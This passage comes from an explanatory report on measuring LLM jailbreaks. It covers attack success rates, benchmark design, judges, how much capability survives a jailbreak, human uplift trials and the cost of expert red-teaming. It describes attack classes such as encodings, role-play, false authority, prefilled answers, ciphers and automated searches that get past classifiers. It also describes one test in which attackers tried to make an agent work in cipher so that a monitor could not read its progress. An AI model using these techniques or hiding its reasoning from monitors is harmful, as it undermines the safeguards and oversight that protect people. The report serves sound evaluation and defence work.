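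Two other attacks, one using a false claim of authority and the other a fabricated start to the model's answer, each succeeded 99.6 percent of the time. The refusals evidently covered little beyond plain requests. Filing this result under the old prompt's family would be misleading, since the other two attacks would still work if that family were blocked.

Fortune (2025) reported that an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, failed on all 50 common jailbreak prompts in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. The V4-Pro result is more informative about repair because the exact text was already public, and blocking an exact text is about the easiest repair there is. The team used DeepSeek's own API, where the company could still add classifiers, which it could not do on downloaded copies.

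SpaceXAI's Grok shows a different pattern. When an experienced tester chose the combinations of techniques, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. For chemistry, explosives, cyberattacks and radiological or nuclear threats, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. This looks like a repair for one subject, perhaps a safeguard that recognises dangerous biology however the prompt presents it. The techniques still worked on other subjects, so a report that listed only techniques would have missed the change.

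### How quickly a developer can block a class

FAR.AI is nevertheless optimistic about repair. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that every weakness the team found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. FAR.AI bases its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on this view. An advanced model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack from a defined set can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

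The set contains 67 building blocks, such as personas, encodings and follow-up messages, which testers can combine into more than 100 million attacks. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted the blocks from public sources instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have patched exact prompts that circulate widely.

They ran 1,500 combinations and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in a domain. They found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Costs differed more than a hundredfold between models.

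Google is more cautious about repair. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes Google as saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and the company gave this as a reason not to handle them through a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree and argue that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was fairly pessimistic about defences against determined misuse until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

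For attacks that resemble known ones, the evidence supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Peng and colleagues blocked most unseen versions after seeing one example of each attack, and two commercial models withstood all the combinations in FAR.AI's test. But Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. A company that already has classifiers, monitoring and a retraining process can probably block one more technique quickly. Google's description better fits building all of that in the first place, or removing the competing objectives from the main model.

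The Minimal Standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which Timm and colleagues consider especially effective against strong defences. An earlier FAR.AI study, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, gives some reason for caution, since attacks developed on one layered system succeeded 33 percent of the time on another that the attackers couldn't inspect. This happened even though the testers allowed the defences a false-positive rate of 15 percent, far more than a practical service could tolerate. All 360 requests in the leaderboard's test set are harmful, so a model that refused everything would pass.

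### What to put in a report meant for repair

A report helps with repair if it identifies the failing layer, the smallest change that flips the result and the variants the testers tried. After the repair, it should add the results of a retest on harmless requests and on variants the developer did not use in making the repair.

Finding the smallest change means removing or replacing one part of the attack and running it again. The parts may work only together. On GPT-4, Wei and colleagues found that encoding only the request worked 9 percent of the time, asking only for an encoded answer worked 6 percent of the time, and doing both worked 34 percent of the time. For attacks with many parts, Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random combinations with and without each part to measure how much it adds on average.

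For example, the testers of Larch, the imaginary model from the first section, succeeded in twelve of sixty attempts on three requests. Their report might call the technique role-play, even though it both gave Larch a character to play and encoded the request.

- **Failing layer:** The provider checks its logs, which the testers can't see. The input classifier passed all twelve prompts, the main model answered them, and the output classifier passed the answers.
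- **Smallest change:** Without the character, the attack still works eleven times in sixty. Without the encoding, it never works. The encoding matters, and "role-play" was the wrong lead.
- **Variants:** The testers try four more encodings, and three of them work.
- **Held-out retest:** The provider trains the input classifier on the original encoding and one of the new ones, keeping the other two successful encodings back. The attack now fails with both encodings from the training set but still works nine times in sixty with the held-out pair. The classifier has learned particular encodings and can't yet recognise the technique.
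- **Harmless requests:** The repaired classifier blocks 2 of 800 ordinary requests, but it also blocks 70 of 200 harmless requests that contain encoded text, most of them from programmers working with data files.

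## Benchmark tests and the attack success rate

The testers of Larch attacked one model with one technique. A benchmark applies the same requests and techniques to many models, so that a developer can tell whether a new version resists attacks better than the last, or a customer can compare suppliers. The usual result is an attack success rate, which depends partly on the model and partly on choices the testers made before testing.

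### How testers arrive at a rate

The testers choose a set of harmful requests, a set of techniques and a number of attempts for each request, and send the resulting prompts to the model. A judge, usually another language model, marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. Then:

attack success rate = answers marked as successes ÷ answers judged

Researchers use "attack success rate" for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of requests that are broken, though. The Larch testers had 12 successes in 180 attempts, or 6.7 percent. If they had counted a request as broken when any of its twenty attempts worked, the rate would have been three requests out of nine, or 33 percent. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) call attacks "single-trial" if they test one finished prompt per request, and "many-trial" if they keep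 going until something works or the budget runs out. They argue that papers must clearly separate the two.

As in the Larch example, testers should also give the success rate for plain requests. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested ten commercial models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that one technique succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 33.8 percent for plain requests, so the technique added about 52 percentage points.

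### How the choices move the number

Most public sets of harmful requests hold between 100 and 500 prompts, and researchers often test on only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40. Such small samples make the measured success rate imprecise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 42 to 58 percent. That interval accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that real attackers' requests resemble the test requests, which are mostly short, repetitive and in English.

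Small technical details can also change the attack success rate. Beyer and colleagues tested an attack called GCG on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. GCG automatically searches for text that makes a model comply when the attacker adds it to a request, and it needs access to the model's weights. The researchers varied details that papers often leave out, such as the formatting around the user's message and the numerical precision of the weights. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent, and dropped to 47 percent when they omitted the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. On an older model, mishandling one invisible character cut the rate from 91 to 63 percent. Each run used only 100 requests, so chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not the largest differences.

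Papers rarely give competing attacks the same budget. At its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 passes through the model for each request. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, needs at most about 60,000, including passes through the second model. Their final success rates therefore don't show which attack is better. To find out, testers can compare success rates at a fixed budget or the budgets needed to reach a fixed success rate.

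Most tests also make the model pick the most likely next word every time, whereas commercial chatbots pick with some randomness. A model that looks safe in the test may still give harmful answers to a sizable share of the same prompts in normal use.

The attack success rate also depends on the judge. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and used two common automated judges to mark more than five million answers. One judge was stricter and consistently gave lower rates. Because the gap varied, reaching 25 percent for some attacks and 24 percent for some models, changing the judge could change which model ranked higher.

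Beyer and colleagues found an example in published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to an automated judge, o1 responded safely to about 87.5 percent and Claude to 78.9 percent. A gap that large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand if the models were equally robust. When people checked the answers, the scores were 92 and 90 percent, a gap that chance would produce 38 percent of the time. The automated judge had made more mistakes against Claude than against o1. (The paper that published the results also relied on larger internal tests, and Beyer and colleagues consider its overall findings sound.)

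In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask more generally when two success rates can be compared. Drawing on statistics and social science measurement theory, they argue that the evidence often fails to support published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. A larger sample wouldn't fix a comparison if the two rates measure different things, as 6.7 percent of attempts and 33 percent of requests do for Larch, or if a rate is a poor measure of what the researchers wanted to know, as it was when the judge treated o1 and Claude differently.

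### One attempt and fifty attempts

Many benchmarks report the chance that a single attempt works, but an attacker can usually try again. Gray Swan, a company that also runs jailbreaking competitions, publishes these single-attempt rates for 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests. In November 2026, the rate for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

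Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of working, whatever happened on the others. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | over 99.9% |

Gemini's attack success rate is four times Astra's on the first attempt but less than twice Astra's after fifty. After 200 attempts, the two models are almost equally vulnerable. On this reasoning, Astra's lower first-attempt rate offers good protection against someone who gives up quickly but little against someone who uses a script to keep trying.

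The reasoning can be badly wrong, however, because the attempts may not be independent. Imagine that 1.4 percent of prompts always work on a model and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one prompt at random has a 1.4 percent chance of success, whether they send it once or fifty times. An attacker who sends fifty different prompts, picked at random, has about a 51 percent chance of at least one success. The published one-attempt rate doesn't show whether success depends on the prompt or on the model's random choice of words.

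Most real cases probably fall in between. For an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen prompt, the formula gives an upper limit, which is reached only if every prompt is equally likely to work. If prompts differ, many repeats go to prompts that would have worked anyway or that never will. The error can be large. In the Larch results, with a 6.7 percent chance per attempt, twenty independent attempts should have broken about 75 percent of the requests, or nearly seven of the nine, but only three broke.

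Repetition does help to some extent. Beyer and colleagues cite work by Hughes and others in which sending the same prompt repeatedly kept raising the success rate, even against leading models. The formula also puts no upper limit on the chance of success for an attacker who learns from each refusal and changes the next prompt. However, a provider that notices fifty similar requests can close the account.

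Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the judge will record a false success. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in a hundred as a success, a model that gave only harmless answers has a 39 percent chance of being recorded as jailbroken after fifty attempts. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking the successes of many-trial attacks by hand.

Gray Swan's competition of November 16 to 27, 2026 suggests that success can vary widely between participants. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8 percent produced a break. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. The 2.8 percent rate therefore doesn't describe the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the successful ones, many of whom had presumably found a method they could reuse. Gray Swan also counts each message as an attempt, so a conversation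 that produces a break on its tenth message counts as one success in ten attempts.

### Fixing the conditions

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to give researchers a shared threat model and scoring method. It criticized papers for calculating costs and success rates in incompatible ways, and noted that many withheld their prompts, so nobody could repeat the work.

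Their benchmark has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, based on OpenAI's usage policies. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, to detect models that refuse any request containing an alarming word. The benchmark also standardizes the system prompts, the formatting and the judge. The researchers compared six candidate judges against three experts' labels for 200 prompts and answers, and picked Llama-3-70B with specially written instructions. People who submit an attack also supply the prompts, the answers and the number of queries they made.

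Chao and colleagues set much stricter rules for scoring than for attackers. They accept both attacks that need the model's weights and attacks that need only a chat window, so readers have to check what access each entry required. They also warn that replaying prompts developed on an undefended model gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against a defended one. This warning applies to any benchmark with a fixed list of attacks.

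*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) puts the limits on the attacker instead. It compares attacks under the same computation budget and the same fluency test, which checks whether a prompt could plausibly occur in ordinary text. The test uses how often short runs of words appear in a very large collection of writing, so it doesn't favour any particular language model. Under these limits, attacks succeeded less often against recent models than earlier papers had reported, and automated searches like GCG did better than attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. The fluency limit is realistic if the provider blocks gibberish, but otherwise real attackers have more freedom than the test allowed.

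### MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0

MLCommons released the first full version of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Like the MLCommons taxonomy, Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who can send only one text message and so can't adapt after a refusal. The team tested eight open-weight models through a commercial hosting service, choosing them mainly by number of downloads.

The 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, came from a pool of about 12,000. The team shortlisted only requests that at least two of twelve models answered unsafely, then favoured those that most models handled safely. The attacks therefore have some refusals to overcome, but the results don't estimate how models treat harmful requests in general.

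The team sent each request unchanged and then in versions rewritten with known attacks. They prepared twelve attacks but left one out of the results because the judge couldn't handle it. The remaining eleven cover seven of the eight categories in the MLCommons taxonomy. An answer counts as unsafe if it gives practical help or treats the harmful act as acceptable, so some "unsafe" answers would not help an attacker.

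| Hazard | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

MLCommons calls the change the "resilience gap". It is largest for the subjects that models refuse most reliably when asked plainly, and most of the difference between subjects disappears under attack. A few answers could noticeably change the starting figures, though. The 1.56 percent for violent crimes is three unsafe answers out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models.

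The gap was 19.8 points in the project's previous benchmark, version 0.5. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall to 7.57 as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The three smaller models in version 1.0 still had an average gap of about 21 points. The team had also used one of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, to tune the attacks and generate some of the prompts, which may have made it look weaker than it was.

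Three of the larger models had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. One was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which answered every harmful request when FAR.AI tested it with an old public jailbreak. The two tests used different requests, judges and hosts, so no single cause explains the contrast, but averaging over attacks could produce much of it. If one attack in eleven always worked and the other ten never did, an attacker who knew which one worked would succeed every time, but the average success rate would be 9 percent, lower than the benchmark's overall rate of unsafe answers to plain requests.

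Maple and colleagues offer other explanations for the negative gaps. A model may fail to understand a disguised request, the judge may fail to understand a disguised answer, or the model may recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse it regardless of content. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Role-play and templates had the highest average rate of unsafe answers, 35.7 percent, while the rates for encoding tricks, direct overrides and changes of wording were all below 15 percent. The rate for encoding may be low partly because some models can't decode the text, as with GPT-3.5 in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

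The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. Against human labels, it passed 16.4 percent of unsafe answers as safe and marked 37.9 percent of safe answers as unsafe. Those error rates can't hold across the benchmark. If the true share of unsafe answers is *u*, the judge should report

0.836*u* + 0.379(1 − *u*)

which is at least 37.9 percent whatever the value of *u*. The judge actually reported 18.65 percent. Using the error rates to correct that result would put the true share at about minus 42 percent. The answers that people labelled were probably harder to judge than most answers in the benchmark, many of which may have been plain refusals. There were 859 of them, from only 15 requests, and a single person labelled all but 40.

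Nobody knows how far the judge's mistakes shift the published rates, and Maple and colleagues say that readers shouldn't treat the rates as precise. They consider the judge stable enough to grade models relative to a reference model, since errors common to all models partly cancel, but they add that the errors may differ between models. For now they withhold each model's results by hazard because they can't give proper margins of error.

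### Gray Swan's tracker and the Artificial Analysis index

Gray Swan tests with both single messages and longer conversations. It takes its attacks from its own competitions, where people adapt their prompts to live models for prize money. The one-attempt rate therefore measures attacks that took a lot of effort to develop but take very little to use. It applies to an attacker who gets a good prompt from someone else and tries it once.

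Including longer conversations can change which model looks safest. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that combining single-message and multi-message tests of closed models gave a different ranking from either test alone. The report is from Cisco, which sells AI security products.

Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that they stay out of training data, while JailbreakBench publishes its prompts so that others can repeat the tests. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train on public prompts and raise their scores without making a model more robust. When prompts are private, however, outsiders have to trust the benchmark's operator about how hard the attacks are.

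Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026). The index combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques, leaving more sophisticated ones for later versions. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the first. It doesn't measure how likely a jailbreak is to succeed, because a developer can raise it just by reducing needless refusals.

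Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. An attacker would face the same conditions, so the results allow a fair comparison of the models' exposure to misuse. However, classifiers may contribute to the closed models' scores, which makes it unfair to compare refusal training using these results.

| Benchmark | What it attacks | Effort it assumes | Main figure |
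|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v1.0, by Maple and colleagues | Eight open-weight models on a hosting service | One message, known attacks, no adapting | Change in unsafe answers when attacks are added |
| Gray Swan's tracker | 54 models, in single messages and conversations | One attempt with an attack from a private collection | Chance of a break |
| Artificial Analysis' index | Closed models as sold; open models without classifiers | Common techniques | Refusals of harmful requests combined with answers to harmless ones |

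None of these figures converts into another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses yet another measure, the cost of breaking a model reliably.

### What to publish with a rate

A reader can't interpret a success rate without the following information.

- What the testers counted (attempts, requests or conversations), how many there were, and a margin of error. Seven breaks in 500 attempts is 1.4 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 percent.
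- Where the requests came from, how the testers selected them, and how often the model answered them when asked plainly.
- The number and types of techniques, whether the testers tuned them on any of the models they then ranked, and the rate for the best technique as well as the average.
- The maximum number of attempts per request. If there was more than one, the report should say whether the testers resent the same prompt, drew a new one or adapted to the last answer, and give the success rate at several points along the way.
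- The exact model version, the date, the access level, the system prompt, the settings for choosing words, and which safeguards were running.
- The judge's rule for success and its error rates in both directions, measured on a sample of answers from the same test. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand.
- How often the same system refused harmless requests.

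## Tests of whether the jailbroken answer is useful

A model can stop refusing and still give a vague or wrong answer, like the one from Larch, which had a flaw that only an expert would have noticed. Researchers can grade the text of an answer or compare it with a known solution, but they need trials with people to find out whether the model helps anyone carry out a task.

### Grading the text

One early paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43 percent of the time on GPT-4. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and got mostly empty or incoherent answers. They found that many papers claimed success rates near 100 percent, often by counting any answer without an explicit refusal as a success.

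Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests and an automated judge. The judge records whether the model refused, then marks the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and again for how convincing it is. After rescaling both marks to run from 0 to 1, it calculates:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal sets "refused" to 1, so the score is 0. An answer rated 3 out of 5 for specificity and 5 out of 5 for convincingness scores 0.75.

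On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated them by an average of 0.48 on this scale, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. The team then used StrongREJECT to score 37 jailbreaks, and most did much worse than the papers that introduced them had reported. On GPT-4o, only two averaged above 0.5. But an attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on all three models tested.

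For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, which made the answers easy to check and safe to publish. StrongREJECT therefore doesn't establish that an answer gives an attacker anything they couldn't already find.

Jailbroken answers often contain disclaimers, role-play and other padding, which can mislead a judge. The judge in *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first splits the answer into pieces and extracts those relevant to the original request. It then checks whether the extract covers the request and whether it still contains padding, and revises the extract until it stops improving. Finally, it decides whether the extract fully answers the request.

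A test of JailMeter used 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them an outright refusal. People judged only 73 to be complete answers to the request. JailMeter agreed with the human labels 97 percent of the time and StrongREJECT 81 percent. That is a poor result for StrongREJECT, because a judge that marked every answer incomplete would have scored 78 percent. StrongREJECT recognised only 26 percent of the complete answers. Another judge recognised 99 percent of the complete answers but also passed most of the incomplete ones.

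The comparison favours JailMeter somewhat, because its designers labelled the answers by the same all-or-nothing standard that JailMeter applies. StrongREJECT gives partial credit, and a partial answer can still help an attacker. JailMeter takes its "evidence" from the answer itself and doesn't check it against outside facts, so a complete, clear but wrong answer could pass.

### Measuring lost accuracy

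A jailbreak can also make the model perform worse. Souly and colleagues tested their jailbreaks on GPT-4o with ordinary exam questions, which gave it no reason to refuse. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower its scores the most.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure this loss. They needed questions with known answers and a model that would answer them freely, to show what it could do without a jailbreak. Truly dangerous questions rarely offer either. The team therefore took harmless maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions and put them off-limits in one of three ways:

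- They gave the model a standing instruction to refuse the topic.
- They trained it further on examples of refusals.
- They had another model reword maths problems to mention things like bombs, which set off Claude 3.5 Haiku's own refusals. They also made versions about unicorns and potions, and kept only the problems that Claude solved in that form, to check that the rewording hadn't spoiled them.

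The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that it loses:

tax = (*B* − *J*) ÷ *B*

Here *B* is the accuracy of the unrestricted model, and *J* is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers. Leaving refusals out of *J* separates the quality of the answers from how often the jailbreak works. If the unrestricted model gets 94 percent right and the jailbroken model gets 47 percent right, the tax is 50 percent.

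The loss of accuracy varied widely across the eight jailbreaks. It was small for fine-tuning and for prompts with many examples of a model complying, but the rewriting attack PAIR reduced accuracy on school maths by up to 92 percent. A jailbreak that just told the model to disregard the standing instruction did not reduce accuracy, so the restriction itself had not damaged the model. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks got an answer more than 99 percent of the time, but jailbreaking reduced accuracy by up to 26 percent.

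A jailbreak's success rate didn't predict its tax. Nor did larger versions of Llama 3.1 lose less than smaller ones.

PAIR's large loss may have more than one cause. The team instructed the prompt-rewriting model not to change the question, but Huang and colleagues found that attacks of this type often drift from the original request. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have been reasonable answers to a changed question. Those answers still wouldn't help an attacker, but a more capable model wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

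### Stronger models lose less

A year later, Anthropic researchers repeated the measurement on newer models and reached a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks, of which 19 used ciphers and nine used other techniques such as role-play. Most came from experienced attackers, either outsiders who had submitted them for rewards or testers at the UK and US government institutes. The rest came from published research.

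The tasks were five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They chose the score without a jailbreak the same way. The table averages the results over the five sets.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
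| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The last column averages the relative losses on the five sets, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from the other two columns. In the bottom row, most of the loss comes from the set on planning laboratory work, where accuracy fell from 97 to 73 percent. On the other four sets, the loss was about 6 percent or less.

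Role-play and other jailbreaks without ciphers generally reduced the stronger models' accuracy by less than 10 percent. Ciphers reduced accuracy more, partly because the model had to decode the question before answering, and stronger models were better at decoding. Accuracy also fell more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions that mostly tested recall.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the averages are limited evidence about current attacks. Some elaborate ciphers still got more than half of a set of harmful requests past them, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that makes classifiers miss a request, got 92 to 100 percent of the requests past the classifier on three models and reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent.

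Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, should not count on jailbroken answers being much worse. Their evidence is strong for question-answering. Both studies found at least one jailbreak that barely reduced performance, and an attacker can choose which jailbreak to use. A model weakened by a jailbreak may also still be very capable. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

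However, the study doesn't show that the tax has disappeared for every attack. It left out attacks that use a second model to write the prompt, which had the largest losses in the earlier work. It also tested only one company's models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

Results may differ on longer tasks. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent doing open-ended biology research, nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40 percent. The attackers wanted the agent to work in cipher throughout so that a monitor couldn't read its progress, but it repeatedly went back to plain text. A better-designed attack might lower the score less, so a developer can't yet rely on the 40 percent drop either.

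### Trials with people

Accuracy tests measure what the model can still do after a jailbreak, but not whether a user can understand the answer and act on it. Uplift studies test this by comparing people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term for such research because the word doesn't specify the study design or what the researchers are estimating, and recent trials measure very different things.

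*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that modelled the stages of a virology project. The researchers randomly assigned half of the 153 participants to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial roughly simulated a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers without reducing the models' accuracy.

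Four of the people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6 percent). The researchers had expected about 40 and 19 percent. With so few completions, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that a typical task was 1.4 times as likely to succeed with a model, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

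Participants in both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hands-on work better than text does. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check, but in AISI's internal studies heavier users were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues caution against using their estimate as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

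The advantage was much larger on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and more than 17 percent with several models. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

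Although these models had their safeguards on, 89.6 percent of the participants who used them gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. The result shows that someone can get considerable help in a sensitive field without an elaborate jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues read it as evidence that the safeguards hardly worked. That may go too far, because some of the problems came from public science benchmarks, and a safeguard aimed at weapons might have had no reason to block them.

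The models on their own often scored higher than the novices using them. On one benchmark, the models averaged 49 percent, compared with 25 percent for assisted novices. Trials with untrained users may therefore understate what a more practised user could get from the same model.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Their participants had limited scientific training and worked on fictional scenarios. One group planned with a search engine, a second with an Amazon model, and a third with a search engine before revising the plan with the model. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

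The researchers confirmed a material advantage only in the radiological domain, although the model sometimes gave expert-level instructions in the other domains. The test took place before release and informed later safeguards, so it doesn't measure what customers could get from the finished product. The test also measured the quality of plans on paper, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that an advantage on paper can shrink in a laboratory.

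Researchers disagree about whether such trials should aim for a yes-or-no answer on material uplift. Gupta and colleagues want developers to set the criteria for material uplift in advance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for these studies, which should instead describe how AI changes people's behaviour.

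The laboratory trial gives some support to the second view, since its step-by-step records were more informative than its completion rates. But companies have to make release decisions. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. A description of behaviour can inform a release decision, but the developer still needs a rule for how much help is too much.

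### Choosing the baseline

Uplift depends as much on the comparison group's tools as on the model. On one benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' study, both groups received the key scientific paper for the task, and the people with models did no better (53 percent) than those without (58 percent). Having the paper may have removed much of the models' advantage, though the benchmark also had other problems, including refusals and a missing instruction.

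At a minimum, the comparison group needs a search engine, because an attacker has one. Keeping that group from using AI is becoming difficult, though. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots at home. Both biology trials blocked or avoided AI summaries in search results. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

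A comparison group without any AI can show what AI adds to the internet, but not what a particular jailbreak adds, because the attacker may have a free model that answers the same request. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold as uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and criticises the developer for not saying how much uplift counts. On a natural reading, those tools now include other companies' models, but the trials described here gave their comparison groups only conventional internet resources.

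Suppose the makers of Larch run a fuller trial in which four groups of 100 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

| Tools | Novices who succeed |
|---|---|
| Search engine | 10 |
| Search engine and a free model | 24 |
| Search engine and Larch with safeguards | 25 |
| Search engine and jailbroken Larch | 31 |

Jailbroken Larch triples the success rate compared with search alone. It adds seven percentage points over the free model, but the groups are so small that the 95 percent interval runs from about −5 to 19 points. The third group also matters because most of Larch's help is available without a jailbreak, so blocking the technique would not remove it.

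As in the Log4Shell example, this uplift would disappear if 31 novices succeeded with a better free model released later, so a report needs to date its baseline and name the models in it. This matters for severity scales that score capability gain and for risk estimates that use uplift figures.

Updating the baseline can also hide a growing danger. If each new model helps only slightly more novices succeed than the last free model did, no single release looks serious, even though the number who can succeed keeps rising. Comparing each model with both the best free alternative and a fixed baseline, such as search alone, would show the increase from that release and the total increase over time.

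## Expert testing and the cost of finding a jailbreak

Tests of usefulness start with a jailbreak that already works, or with a model whose classifiers are turned off. An attacker first has to find the jailbreak, which has become difficult on the best-protected models. Developers and government institutes therefore have skilled people try to jailbreak a model and record how much effort it takes.

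A success rate tells us little when safeguards are strong. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't tell from that result which model is harder to break, or whether either would withstand a month of attacks by an expert. A low rate can also understate the danger, because an attacker who fails 9,999 times and then finds a universal jailbreak has a success rate of only 0.01 percent.

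Testers measure effort in several units.

| Unit | What it measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Human labour | Experts work at different speeds, and people misreport their time |
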